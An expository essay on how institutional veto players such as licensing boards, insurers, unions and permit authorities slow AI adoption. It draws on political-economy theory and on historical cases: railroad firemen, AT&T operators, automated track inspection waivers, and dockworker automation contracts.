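# Institutional veto players as a brake on AI deployment and takeoff speed

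## Veto players, AI adoption and takeoff speed: the basic ideas

Institutional veto players are people or bodies that must agree before existing rules can change. State medical boards, bar associations, insurers, labor unions and city councils can all be veto players for artificial intelligence (AI). Even if the software works and customers want it, it may be unlawful to use, or nobody may be willing to pay for it, until the institution consents. Economists and AI researchers are interested in veto players partly because they may affect how abruptly AI changes the world.

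A recurring question is what an institution slows when it forbids an AI system to do a job the system can do. The prohibition may slow only one use in one state. It may slow the spread of AI through a whole industry, and with it the gains in output that people expect from AI. Or it may slow the development of AI itself. That is a much larger claim and needs different evidence, since a rule that keeps software from renewing prescriptions does not restrict how a company trains its next model. Most of the well-documented conflicts are American and may not be a guide to other countries, because the United States has fifty state governments, many private insurers and state-by-state licensing of occupations.

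### Veto players and veto points

The term "veto player" comes from political science. George Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, compared governments by their capacity to change policy. He argued that change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move further apart, and as each becomes more internally united. Tsebelis wrote mainly about presidents, legislative chambers and coalition parties, but allowed that powerful interest groups could count as veto players "at least in the policy areas of their concern."

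To illustrate the theory, suppose points on a line represent how much of a task the law allows AI to do. The status quo is 0, where only a human may do the task, and higher numbers allow AI to do more. Three bodies must agree to any change, and each accepts any proposal closer to its ideal point than 0 is.

| Veto player | Ideal point | Accepts changes between |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing board | 1 | 0 and 2 |
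| Legislature | 6 | 0 and 12 |
| Governor | 10 | 0 and 20 |

All three agree only on changes between 0 and 2. Without the board, the range would run from 0 to 12. Removing the legislature would not change the range, because the board and the governor alone confine it to between 0 and 2. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls this absorption, meaning that a veto player whose position lies between those of others adds no constraint. Counting the agencies that must sign off on an AI product can therefore mislead. Five more agencies with ideal points between 1 and 10 would add paperwork and perhaps years of delay, but they would not narrow the range of possible agreements.

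It also matters who makes the proposal. If the governor can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the highest the board will accept is just under 2. Without the board, the governor can propose 10, and the legislature will agree because 10 is closer to its preferred 6 than 0 is. Removing one body with modest views therefore moves the result from about 2 to 10.

The position of the status quo matters as much as the list of players. Once a compromise has brought the law to 1, the board has what it wants and no further change can pass. Now suppose instead that the law never mentioned the task and AI already does it freely, so the status quo is at 10. The governor will then veto any restriction, and the same system that kept AI out in the first case will prevent regulation. The Russell Sage Foundation's *George Tsebelis*, a short account of his research, makes the general point that institutions of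 this kind affect the pace of legislative change more than its direction.

Real bodies are more complicated than points on a line because they care about several things at once, learn, and bargain. A licensing board is also an unusual veto player because the legislature that created it can overrule or bypass it. Utah, for example, left its medical licensing board out of a decision on AI prescription renewals. There are older examples in national politics. Tsebelis recalls that when President Mitterrand refused to sign the ordinances of a hostile parliamentary majority in France, the majority passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

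In *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results*, Ellen Immergut (1990) asked why doctors defeated government health plans in some countries and lost in others. In Switzerland, France and Sweden, the profession held a legal monopoly on medical practice, and elite private practitioners objected to much the same reforms. Swedish doctors fared worst, even though they were the scarcest of the three groups and nearly all belonged to one association, which should have strengthened their position. In 1969 the Swedish government put all hospital doctors on salary and ended their private practice in public hospitals.

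Immergut's explanation is based on veto points, the stages in a decision at which opponents can stop it. In Switzerland, opponents had the referendum, which they used in 1949 to defeat a tuberculosis and insurance law that one chamber of parliament had passed unanimously and the other with three dissenting votes. The threat of another referendum then led the government to drop compulsory insurance and fee controls from its next plan before parliament saw it. Swiss chiropractors, whom the medical association did not recognize, gathered nearly 400,000 signatures on a petition and won insurance coverage over the doctors' protests. Swedish governments had stable majorities and faced no such obstacle, except briefly in 1948, when the Social Democrats abandoned a plan for a national health service because they feared the approaching election.

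France is the most telling case because the doctors stayed the same while the constitution changed. Under the Fourth Republic, with its unstable coalitions, the doctors blocked fee controls through friendly members of parliament. The 1958 constitution let the executive legislate by decree, and within two years the de Gaulle government had imposed fee controls and full-time salaried hospital posts. The doctors' strike collapsed in a few months because any doctor could now sign a contract with the insurance funds and offer patients better reimbursement. Immergut concluded that there are "veto points within political systems and not veto groups within societies." If she is right, a profession may be able to block an AI tool in one state but not in another, even when its strength and arguments are the same in both.

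Three countries are a small sample, and later cases fit less well. *Veto Points Revisited* (2021) compares health reforms in Slovakia and Hungary. Slovakia's government passed radical changes in 2002–2004 although the opposition had many chances to block them, while Hungary's reform failed in 2006–2008 although the opposition had few. The article attributes the difference to how settled each country's party system was, so the effect of a veto point also depends on whether anyone is able to use it.

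### Why small groups win, and when they lose

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation for why a legislature would keep a rule that costs most people money. Suppose a rule reserves some task for 1,000 practitioners and costs each of a million customers $10 a year. The practitioners stand to gain up to $10,000 each, so they will organize, paying dues, hiring a lobbyist and attending hearings. Hardly any customer will give up an afternoon to save $10, especially when repeal would benefit those who stayed home just as much. In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Olson extended the argument to technology, which small organized groups resist when it threatens their income.

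Joel Mokyr's *Technological Inertia in Economic History* (1992) traces this resistance through several centuries. Mokyr argues that it nearly always takes place outside the market, because the losers cannot compete on price. They turn to licensing, safety regulation and tariffs, or to strikes and arson. An English law of 1551 banned the gig mill, a machine for finishing woolen cloth, and Parliament did not repeal it until 1809. In 1561 the Nuremberg city council made a coppersmith promise not to sell his improved lathe to anyone outside his craft. Concentration mattered here too. Britain's handloom weavers had as much to lose as any trade in history, but they were more diffuse than the people who gained from the power loom, and their riots in the 1820s failed to slow its spread. Mokyr credits much of Britain's lead in the Industrial Revolution to a state that consistently sided with the innovators.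 In the West of England, where resistance was well organized, the woolen industry declined and other regions took the business.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, doubted that economic losers explain very much. Groups such as the Luddites rarely stopped a major change in the end. There is also a logical difficulty: a group strong enough to block a technology should be strong enough to let it in and tax the proceeds, which would leave everyone richer. So the two economists proposed that the groups that block are those that expect to lose political power. Their model has an incumbent who compares two chances of staying in power, q if it blocks the technology and s if it does not. Write T for the value of holding power, P for the incumbent's profit under the old technology, R for the tax it could collect from the new one, and C for the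 cost of blocking. The incumbent blocks when

(q − s)T + P − sR > C.

Suppose T = 10, P = 3, R = 5 and C = 1. For an incumbent whose power is safe either way (q = s = 1), the left side is 3 − 5 = −2, so the incumbent allows the technology. If adoption would cut its chance of survival to one half, the left side becomes 5 + 3 − 2.5 = 5.5, and it blocks. Acemoglu and Robinson interpret the history of the railways in the same way, though they call this reading speculative. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 kilometers of track and the Russian empire had 501. On their reading, landowners in both countries stood to lose economically from industry, but only those in Russia expected to lose control of the state because of it. A later paper, *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2002), adds that elites seldom block when they are firmly entrenched or face strong political competition.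 Blocking is more likely between these extremes, when competition is limited and the elite feels threatened.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile once we notice that they concern different scales. Clothworkers kept one machine out for more than two centuries, and Britain industrialized anyway, so a long delay in one occupation is compatible with almost no delay in the economy as a whole. The political account also suggests why money may not settle disputes over AI. Acemoglu and Robinson stress that nobody can credibly promise to compensate the powerful after the change has taken their power away. A union or profession that expects automation to shrink its membership has the same reason to distrust a deal, because in ten years it may be too small to enforce it.

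### How licensing spread in the United States

Professions get their veto power mainly from occupational licenses, government credentials that people must hold to do a job legally. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest history of licensing, recording when each of 48 states began to regulate more than 250 occupations between 1870 and 2020. Licensing laws covered the jobs of about 5 or 6 percent of American workers in 1950 and cover those of more than 20 percent now. Part of the rise came from growth in occupations that states already licensed, such as nursing, but without new laws after 1950, coverage would have reached only about 12 percent.

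To test whether organized practitioners influence regulation, the four economists and political scientists collected the founding dates of 411 state associations in nine occupations, among them lawyers, physicians, pharmacists and nurses. They compared states where an association had just formed with states where the same occupation had none. Regulation was about 20 percentage points more likely within five years of the founding. The likelihood had not been rising beforehand, which makes it harder to argue that associations simply formed where a law was already on its way. National associations had no direct effect of this kind. Civil engineers provide a check on the main result, because their national society at first opposed licensing, and the founding of their state associations made no difference.

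Competition also affected when states regulated occupations. Between 1870 and 1940, states regulated an occupation sooner when more immigrants were entering it, and many of the early statutes required citizenship or English. AI is a different kind of competitor, but it gives incumbents a similar incentive.

Licensing rules also last, since states permanently repealed fewer than 5 percent of the policies in the data, often after the occupation had nearly disappeared, as with horseshoers and watchmakers. More than half of the milder rules, which protect a job title or require workers to register, later became full licensing. In terms of the worked example, the status quo near 0 is old, common and hard to change.

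### The case for licensing

Licensing still has a legitimate purpose. Patients usually cannot tell a good diagnosis from a bad one, even afterward, and a lawsuit cannot undo a fatal dose. Licensing screens practitioners before harm occurs. It also gives the public someone to hold responsible, and the state can revoke the license.

Data on which occupations are licensed support this view about as strongly as the association data support the other. Carollo and colleagues scored occupations from descriptions of their tasks. An occupation one standard deviation above average in how serious its errors and decisions are was about 7 percentage points more likely to be regulated in a given state in 2020, and the same was true of complexity. States also regulated riskier jobs earlier. They choose the form of regulation sensibly too, tending to license work that is both risky and complex and to use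 voluntary certification for work that is complex but not especially dangerous. Barbers and cosmetologists are the exception, because every state licenses them although their work scores low on both risk and complexity.

The same law can serve both public and private motives. The blog Conversable Economist illustrates this with the old example of an alliance between Baptists, who wanted limits on alcohol for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who profited from those limits. Medicine may be another example. Few people want untrained surgeons, but the United States has only 2.7 practicing physicians per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.8 in the rich countries of the OECD, and its medical schools reject more than half of their applicants. Carollo and colleagues use a model to argue that a profession gains from rules that customers value, because these rules raise demand for its services. In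 their model, the profession then pushes the rules further than the public interest warrants, because newcomers bear most of the burden. Their data show where licensing arose, but not whether it improved services.

New technology gives another reason for caution. Mokyr observes that most inventions are duds that deserve to fail, and some resistance spares society from trying them all. Nobody can tell in advance which ones are duds. AI raises the stakes of that uncertainty because a flaw in a widely used model can recur in every clinic that runs it, whereas a careless doctor harms only their own patients. An institution's demands give some indication of its motives. A board that asks for error rates and a supervised trial may eventually approve an AI system. If it insists on a license holder whatever the error rate, it is probably defending the license, though it may also believe that a person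 should answer for the result.

### Four instruments

Institutions slow AI with four main instruments, and these differ in what they stop.

The license works through scope of practice, the set of tasks that the law reserves for holders of a particular credential. Doing those tasks without the license is illegal, usually throughout a state. A legislature can change which tasks are reserved, or suspend the restriction for one company through a regulatory sandbox, a program that relaxes some rules for a limited time under supervision.

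Public programs and insurers, which health economists call payers, decide which medical services to cover and at what rate. Their payment rules do not prohibit hospitals from buying AI tools that no payer reimburses, but most hospitals will not buy many such tools.

Labor contracts bind only the employers who sign them, and only until they expire. But they can specify exactly which machines may do which tasks, and unions can back them with the threat of a strike.

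A permit applies to a particular place or shipment. For example, a city may permit a driverless taxi fleet, a county may permit a data center, and a national government may permit the export of advanced chips. A company that fails to get a local permit can often try another county. It can also ask a higher level of government for preemption, meaning rules that override state or local ones. Permits are especially important because some of them govern the inputs to AI development, while the other three mostly govern its uses.

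### Capability, adoption and growth

"Slowing AI" can mean slowing gains in capability, adoption, or economic growth. Capability is what the best systems can do, whether or not anybody uses them. Deployment is a technology's first use on real tasks, and adoption is its later spread among people, firms and places. Economic growth is the rise in total output, and it can lag behind both capability and adoption. If AI does nine steps of a job in seconds but the law reserves the tenth for a human, the tenth step becomes a bottleneck, meaning that it limits output however fast the other nine become.

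A veto usually affects adoption first. Whether it also slows takeoff depends on how closely AI development is tied to adoption. Less adoption means less revenue for AI companies, and perhaps less money for chips and research. Mokyr noted a similar feedback in older technologies, where strong resistance discouraged people from inventing at all. But investors also pay for expected revenue, and a laboratory can use its own AI for research without approval from an outside body such as a medical board.

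The same distinction appears in the debate on takeoff speed, or how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), defined takeoff by capability and sorted it by duration: minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or longer for a slow one. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, also measured capability, but by the share of the economy's cognitive work that AI could automate. He defined takeoff as the time from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of that work to when it could automate all of it. Because he measured what AI could do, a law against using such a system does not by itself slow takeoff under his definition.

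In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic definition of slow takeoff. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. At 3 percent annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be an upheaval at least as large as the industrial revolution. Researchers usually call AI transformative if it would cause change on that scale.

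A licensing rule can thus change takeoff speed in Christiano's sense without changing it in Bostrom's, though the direction of the change is not obvious. Vetoes that hold back everyday uses would delay growth. But if they held until far more capable systems overcame them all at once, the world might skip the four-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as fast. Estimating the size of these effects requires growth models, and the answer depends on which tasks the vetoes cover and how long they last.

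## Railroad firemen and telephone operators: two past automations

Two completed cases give a rough idea of how long a veto can last and what it delays. American railroads switched to diesel locomotives while a union contract kept firemen in the cab, although diesels had no fire to tend. No union or licensing board had the power to stop the telephone company AT&T from replacing its operators with mechanical switches, yet that change took longer than the railroads' move to diesel.

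### Firemen on diesel locomotives

The first railroad firemen chose and loaded wood for the locomotive, and later firemen shoveled coal. Diesel locomotives, which appeared in the late 1920s, did not need this work. From 1933 the firemen's union, the Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen, negotiated agreements with individual railroads to keep its members on the new engines. According to the D.C. Circuit in *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. Akron & Barberton Belt Railroad Company* (1967), the union and nearly all American railroads signed the National Diesel Agreement in 1937, which put a "fireman-helper" on practically every diesel. Later contracts, including one in 1950, kept similar terms.

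The union defended the rule even when only a few engines were involved. In late 1947 it sent a strike ballot to its members on the Pennsylvania Railroad over three yard diesels that ran without firemen, according to Presidential Emergency Board 61's *PEB 061 Report*.

Federal law favored whichever side preferred the existing rules. Under the Railway Labor Act, work rules stay in force until the parties have gone through a long sequence of notices, conferences and mediation. A railroad that wanted to drop its firemen therefore had to either get the union's consent or exhaust the procedure and then risk a strike.

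Some states added their own veto. Full-crew laws set a train's minimum crew, so a railroad there needed the legislature's agreement as well as the union's to go below it. While the union contract required at least as many people, the law made no practical difference, a situation Tsebelis calls absorption. The law began to matter once the contract no longer required that many. The Supreme Court later held, in a case from Arkansas, that the act of Congress that broke the deadlock over firemen had left the state's full-crew laws in force.

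The railroads began their campaign against the firemen's jobs in 1956, when they were losing traffic to other kinds of transport. They proposed that management alone decide which locomotives needed a fireman, then backed down and accepted a three-year moratorium. They tried again when it ran out. The trial court opinion *225 F. Supp. 11* dates the open conflict to November 2, 1959, when the railroads gave notice that they planned to eliminate firemen from freight and yard service. The unions answered with proposals to extend the use of firemen. A commission that President Eisenhower appointed reported in 1962, and the railroads broadly accepted its findings while the unions rejected them. In March 1963 the Supreme Court ruled that the parties had used up the procedures in the Railway Labor Act, so the unions could strike and the railroads could impose their own rules.

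In August 1963, with a national strike close, Congress passed a law that sent the dispute to a seven-member board for binding arbitration. Presidential Emergency Board 177 later described this in its *PEB 177 Report* as the first time Congress had ordered compulsory arbitration to prevent a national rail strike. The arbitration board issued its award on November 26, 1963 (*305 F. Supp. 1142*, W.D. Mo. 1969). Time magazine reported that the arbitrators found almost all of the 33,000 firemen on diesel freight and yard trains "not necessary."

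The award let the railroads eliminate 90 percent of the positions, but how they had to treat each fireman depended on his seniority. Firemen with more than ten years of active service kept a job until they retired or resigned. Those with two to ten years got a comparable job, and newer ones received severance pay. By 1967, according to the D.C. Circuit, the railroads had cut 18,000 firemen, paid about $36 million in separation benefits and found comparable work for 1,200.

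### Did the union delay the diesel?

If the union had kept diesels out, the number of diesels should have stayed low until the firemen lost. The court and press accounts give figures for only a few dates, but the order of events is clear.

| Date | Diesel's share of operations | Firemen |
|---|---|---|
| 1937 | Early in the changeover | Contract requires them on practically all diesels |
| Late 1950s | Almost 100 percent | Contract still requires them |
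| 1963 | Almost 100 percent | About 33,000 on diesel freight and yard trains |
| 1967 | Almost 100 percent | About 18,000 fewer |

The railroads had almost finished switching from steam to diesel before they won the right to remove the fireman from the cab. The union mainly delayed the labor savings. That delay lasted 26 years counting from the 1937 agreement, or about seven counting from the railroads' first serious attempt to end it.

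Diesels could spread despite the rule requiring firemen on them, as long as they saved enough on fuel and repairs. Suppose a diesel costs a railroad $10,000 a year more to own than the steam engine it replaces, and a fireman earns $4,000. Without the rule, the railroad buys the diesel if it saves more than $6,000 a year on fuel and repairs; the rule raises that threshold to $10,000. It therefore changes the decision only for diesels that save between $6,000 and $10,000. As diesels improved, fewer would have fallen in that range. The union clearly did not stop diesels from replacing steam engines, but it may have postponed some early purchases. Estimating how many would require yearly counts of both engines and firemen.

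This result depends on the diesel having advantages besides saving wages. An employer who had to keep paying the wage would gain nothing from a machine whose only benefit was saving it. Contracts and laws that require a human alongside an AI system should therefore delay systems bought only to cut staff more than systems that also do the work better or faster.

### How the job ended

The unions expected the old diesel agreements to revive when the award expired in early 1966. The D.C. Circuit held instead that the award had created a "new plateau" of work rules, which would continue until someone changed them through the ordinary procedures of the Railway Labor Act. Congress's temporary measure therefore had a lasting effect, and the preference for existing rules, which had protected the firemen since 1937, now protected the railroads.

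The fireman's job had no single end date because the senior men could stay until they chose to leave. The aftermath was still in court in 1970, some forty years after the first diesels, when the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dealt with it in *Bangor and Aroostook Railroad Company v. Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen*.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that nobody can credibly promise to compensate a group after it has lost its power, but here a federal statute made the award binding, so the promise did not depend on the railroads' goodwill. The union still fought the award in court. Lifetime security for existing members did nothing to preserve the union itself, which would have few new members.

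### Telephone operators at AT&T

Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented a mechanical telephone switch in 1889 that connected calls without an operator plugging wires into a board. He offered it to AT&T's Bell System, which did not reply, according to the Richmond Fed. Bell managers thought human operators gave better and more flexible service, and they disliked making customers do the dialing.

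*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why AT&T took so long to replace its operators with mechanical switching. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919, thirty years after mechanical switching was invented. Dial service reached 32 percent of the Bell System by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. The last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, closed in June 1978. AT&T had seemed an ideal adopter. It had capital and skilled managers, made its own equipment, and by the 1920s was the largest employer in the country, with operators making up more than half of its workforce.

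The two economists combined the company's archives with a new record of when cities switched to dialing. Local newspapers had to tell readers when to start dialing, so the economists reviewed more than 26,000 newspaper pages and added AT&T's own list for larger cities. They identified 688 cities that had switched by April 1940. They measured the effect on jobs using individual census records from 1910 to 1940 for 2,992 cities, 332 of which had switched by 1940. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the change cut the number of operators by nearly half relative to places that had not yet switched. Telephone companies there also employed more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers, which suggests that the change affected much more of their operations than the switchboard.

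According to the archives, operators were difficult to replace because they did more than connect calls. They also timed calls, wrote billing tickets, helped callers who did not know a number and handled emergencies. Telephone sets, directories and prices were all designed for a system in which an operator answered. Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name, but a dial had only digits, so AT&T printed letters beside the digits to let customers dial the start of the name. It also had to rewire or replace exchanges, teach the public to dial and persuade skeptical managers at its regional companies.

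Feigenbaum and Gross express the difficulty in a model where one central task, such as switching, enters into every other activity. Automating a task lowers costs, but a mismatch between the central task and the others raises them. Let α/2 be the saving from automating one task, and β the benefit of having both tasks in an activity use the same technology. Leaving aside the cost of the equipment and some scaling for complexity, the cost of each activity is:

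- 1 − β if people do both tasks;
- 1 − α/2 if a machine does only the central task;
- 1 − α − β if machines do both.

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.15, these costs are 0.85, 0.90 and 0.65. Automating the switchboard alone raises the company's costs, although automating everything would cut them by almost a quarter. Such a firm can reasonably leave a working machine unused for years while it redesigns the rest of the business.

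That explains the slow start better than it explains the sixty years after Norfolk, which Feigenbaum and Gross attribute mostly to the size of local markets. A network of Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so a town with 1,000 subscribers has about half a million and a city with 100,000 has about five billion. Manual switching therefore became unmanageable in cities long before it was a burden in small towns. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least begun to mechanize, compared with 7 percent of those ranked below 500th.

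AT&T was under some outside control. Regulators had to approve its prices, and Congress held hearings on the lost jobs, where union representatives faced company executives. But Feigenbaum and Gross argue that price regulation, if anything, encouraged the company to buy equipment, because it could use capital spending to justify higher rates. They cannot settle whether a competitor would have forced AT&T to move faster. The delay was not unique to American institutions. Under state-owned postal services, Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia made the same change between 1912 and 1991.

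Diesels took over nearly all railroad operation within roughly three decades of their first appearance, even though a powerful union insisted on crews for them. Mechanical telephone switching took nine decades from invention to completion. The comparison is loose, since a diesel pulls the same train on the same track, while a switch changes how every customer makes a call. Still, it suggests that blaming a veto for the whole time between a working AI system and its general use would be misleading. A hospital that has not reorganized its records, staffing and billing may leave a diagnostic tool unused whether or not the medical board approves it. The shipping container, which Feigenbaum and Gross mention as a parallel, needed new ships and ports as well as fewer longshoremen. Estimating the delay a veto causes therefore requires an estimate of how quickly adoption would have gone without it.

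The veto made a more obvious difference to the workers. *Answering the Call of Automation*, a companion paper by Feigenbaum and Gross, found that young women entering the labor market after the change were no less likely to work, because clerical and service jobs grew. But women who were already operators were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work a decade later. They had nothing like the lifetime guarantee that the senior firemen received.

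### Automated track inspection

Railroads and unions are now having a similar argument about track inspection. Automated systems measure track geometry, such as the spacing and alignment of the rails, from a moving train. Federal rules dating from 1971 require people to inspect most main track visually, generally twice a week. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the safety regulator, can waive these rules.

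Railroads need a waiver to reduce human inspections but not to run the machines, as BMWED, the track workers' union, points out. The rule works much like the firemen's contract, and like proposals to require human monitors in driverless cars. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulation has slowed the adoption of automated inspection despite its demonstrated benefits. That argument is complicated by the fact that the rules directly restrict replacing inspectors, though a railroad that cannot save on inspectors has less reason to buy more machines.

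The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) has gone back and forth on automated track inspection for years. In its decision letter on the current waiver, the FRA (2025) wrote that it approved trials in 2018 and gave BNSF, a large railroad, a waiver in 2021, but refused a similar request from Norfolk Southern in 2022 and ended the remaining trials. An advisory group met 11 times and closed in 2024 without a consensus. According to FreightWaves' *Feds OK automation, say railroads can make fewer visual track safety checks*, the agency at one stage proposed requiring railroads to ensure that automated inspection would not eliminate jobs. BNSF went to court when the FRA refused to expand the railroad's program, and a federal appeals court found the agency's reasoning "arbitrary and capricious," as the advocacy group Aii reports in *Automated track inspection goes national*.

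In April 2025 the railroads' trade association asked to cut visual track inspections from twice a week to twice a month. It argued that track-measuring machines catch defects earlier, and that fewer inspections on foot or by vehicle would mean fewer injuries. The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology* reports the railroads' claim that safety had improved in trials even at the lower frequency. On December 5, 2025, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) granted part of the request. For five years, any railroad may drop to one visual inspection a week if it measures the track by machine at least monthly. It must return to two a week if the machines find more than 2 geometry defects per 100 miles, or more than 0.1 per 100 miles of the most serious kind. The railroads had wanted up to 72 hours to deal with a defect, but the FRA allowed 24 and required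 immediate protection for the serious ones.

Union Pacific began using the waiver in March 2026 and BNSF in April. CSX gave notice that it would start on July 1, when BMWED expected the waiver to cover nearly a third of the large railroads' track. Norfolk Southern's waiver took effect on August 2, but in late October the railroad told the Altoona Mirror (*Norfolk Southern*, 2026) that it had not reduced visual inspections around Altoona, Pennsylvania. Four trains had derailed near the city that year, two of them after August 2. Because inspections there had not been reduced, these derailments are not evidence against reducing them.

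BMWED's main evidence is that inspectors found 2,560 defects in the first month of reduced inspections on BNSF's southern network, while the machines found 157. The union says that 74 percent of track defects, including bad ties, loose fasteners and washouts, can be detected only by a person. But inspectors and machines are often used to find different kinds of defects. In CSX's figures for April 2026, which BMWED published in *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026), inspectors found 252 defects, none of which concerned geometry. The machines found 60 geometry defects in less than half the mileage, although inspectors could not confirm a third of the machines' findings. On BNSF, by contrast, inspectors had found 156 geometry defects.

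These totals are a good argument against abolishing visual inspection, but the waiver does not abolish it, and they are little help in judging whether the second weekly visit is needed. To judge that, the FRA needs to know how many dangerous defects appear and grow in the extra days between inspections, and whether the machines catch them. Only railroads that reduce their inspections can supply this information. The agency made the same point in its letter, and noted that several railroads in the earlier trials had never inspected less often than the law requires.

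The unions have taken the dispute to Congress. On May 21, 2026, a House committee voted 35–31 to add a twice-weekly minimum for visual inspection to a large transportation bill (BMWED, 2026). The FRA can waive the requirement while it is a regulation, but presumably could not if it became a statute. The same day, the committee voted 54–11 for a rail safety measure that includes two-person crews, a requirement similar to the earlier full-crew laws. Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026) reports that President Trump backed the rail safety measure while seeking union support for Republicans in the midterm elections. The bill had not become law by early November, when Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, urged Congress to abandon it. Unless Congress acts, the waiver runs until December 2030, and the FRA will decide after its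 first year whether to allow even fewer inspections.

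## Union contracts on the docks and in film and television

Union contracts set pay and working conditions, and some also give the union a veto over machines by barring the employer from introducing them until the union agrees. Dockworkers, screenwriters and actors in the United States have all won such terms since 2023, and each group went on strike during negotiations.

### How a contract becomes a veto

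On the docks, the union contract binds nearly every employer. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts, and the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX) bargains for shipping lines, terminal operators and port associations. USMX's *Master Contract* covers container work in all ports from Maine to Texas where its members' ships may call. A shipping line gains little by refusing to sign, because the union may then refuse to load or unload its ships.

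The union's veto depends on the threat of a strike, so an employer has to compare what the machines would save with what a strike would cost. Suppose a group of terminals expects new equipment to save $50 million a year, starting in the third year of a six-year contract. A ban would cost the group $200 million over the contract. If a strike costs it $20 million a day, the group should accept the ban when it expects the union to hold out for more than ten days. If the equipment would save nothing, the ban costs nothing, and the employer can agree to it in exchange for a concession. A ban in a contract therefore does not show that it stopped anyone from automating.

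Dockworkers can do a lot of damage in a few days, since a closed port also idles ships, trucks and factories. Shippers cannot easily go elsewhere. East and Gulf Coast ports make up 15 of the country's 20 largest container ports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Port Automation and Payroll Fraud*. Screenwriters' strikes take longer to hurt studios, which have finished films and scripts in stock. The writers' 2023 strike lasted 148 days, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023).

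Most contracts bar strikes while they are in force. After a contract expires, federal law generally requires a private employer to keep most of the old terms in place while it negotiates new ones. But the union may then strike, and the employer may impose its final offer if talks reach a deadlock. The union therefore has to defend its rules on machines every few years, often after the machines have improved.

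### How West Coast dockworkers sold their consent

In 1960 most dockworkers still moved cargo piece by piece. On the West Coast, union rules fixed the size of work gangs and sometimes made them handle the same goods twice. That year the dockworkers' union there, the ILWU, signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement, described in Marc Levinson's history of the shipping container, *The Box* (2006). The union gave up most of those rules and let employers bring in machines. In return, employers agreed to pay about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and for a minimum weekly income if machines reduced the available work. They also promised not to lay off fully registered members. Newer workers without full registration had no such guarantee, like the most junior firemen on the railroads.

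The ILA's current contract still includes a charge, dating from 1960, of $1 per ton on containerized cargo that ILA members did not pack or unpack. The money supplements dockworkers' wages. This partly avoids Acemoglu and Robinson's problem of credible compensation, because the payments rise with container use. Members therefore benefit as the technology spreads, at least while the union is strong enough to collect.

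According to the Pacific Maritime Association (2025), which represents West Coast employers, the ILWU made a further concession in 2008 by agreeing to let them automate terminals in return for "substantial benefits," and an arbitrator has upheld that right. S&P Global reported that in a later contract the union won a set number of mechanics for automated terminals but was less successful in offsetting its earlier concessions. The right to automate was now part of the status quo, and employers could defend it by withholding their consent to any change, as in Tsebelis's theory.

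### The 2024 strike and the contract that followed

On the East and Gulf coasts, the ILA's contract expired on September 30, 2024, and its members walked out the next day. Fortune (2025) put the number of strikers at 45,000. They returned after three days with a 62 percent raise over six years, but the two sides had not agreed on automation and gave themselves until January 15 to settle it. They reached a deal a week before the deadline. USMX later wrote of "a prolonged impasse over technology and the threat of a second strike." The contract, signed on March 11, 2025, covers 24,000 container workers at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*.

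The contract runs through September 30, 2030. Until then, employers may not develop fully automated terminals or use fully automated container-handling equipment, which the contract defines as "devoid of human interaction." They also may not use remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers on and off ships.

Employers may still install the smaller gantry cranes that stack containers in the yard, and workers may operate them remotely with software assistance. A union member must control the crane's movements when it handles cargo for ships and trucks, and each new crane needs at least one operator while the terminal is serving both at once. *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, published by Labor Notes, described this as one added job per semi-automated crane, including at terminals that already had them. But the printed contract keeps existing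 cranes at their current staffing and applies the new minimum only to later ones. Labor Notes also reported that these cranes need less labor than conventional equipment even with the extra job, and that the Port of Virginia plans to add 36 to its 116.

For most other new technology, the employer must complete a procedure before it buys anything:

1. The employer notifies the union and describes the technology, the staffing it needs and the new work it will create.
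2. The employer and the local union have 120 days to agree. Union and employer leaders then have up to 30 days to review any agreement.
3. If the local talks fail, a national committee with three members from each side has 30 days to settle the matter.
4. If the committee also fails, the dispute goes to an arbitrator within another 30 days. The arbitrator must rule within 30 days after the hearing ends, and the decision is binding.

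A dispute that goes through every stage takes about seven months, plus the hearing. The union can therefore delay a remotely operated yard crane or new software, but cannot block either permanently. It can veto only fully automated equipment and remote ship-to-shore cranes. If an audit finds that a terminal broke the rules, the terminal pays $10,000 a day. The union may stop work if the terminal refuses to acknowledge the violation, and that threat is probably the bigger deterrent for a large operator.

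The contract also covers office software. Unionized clerks track containers in the yard, and the contract assigns them the computer work this involves. An AI system that took over the tracking would therefore raise the question of whether it was doing work reserved for the clerks, even if it never moved a container.

### Does the contract limit automation?

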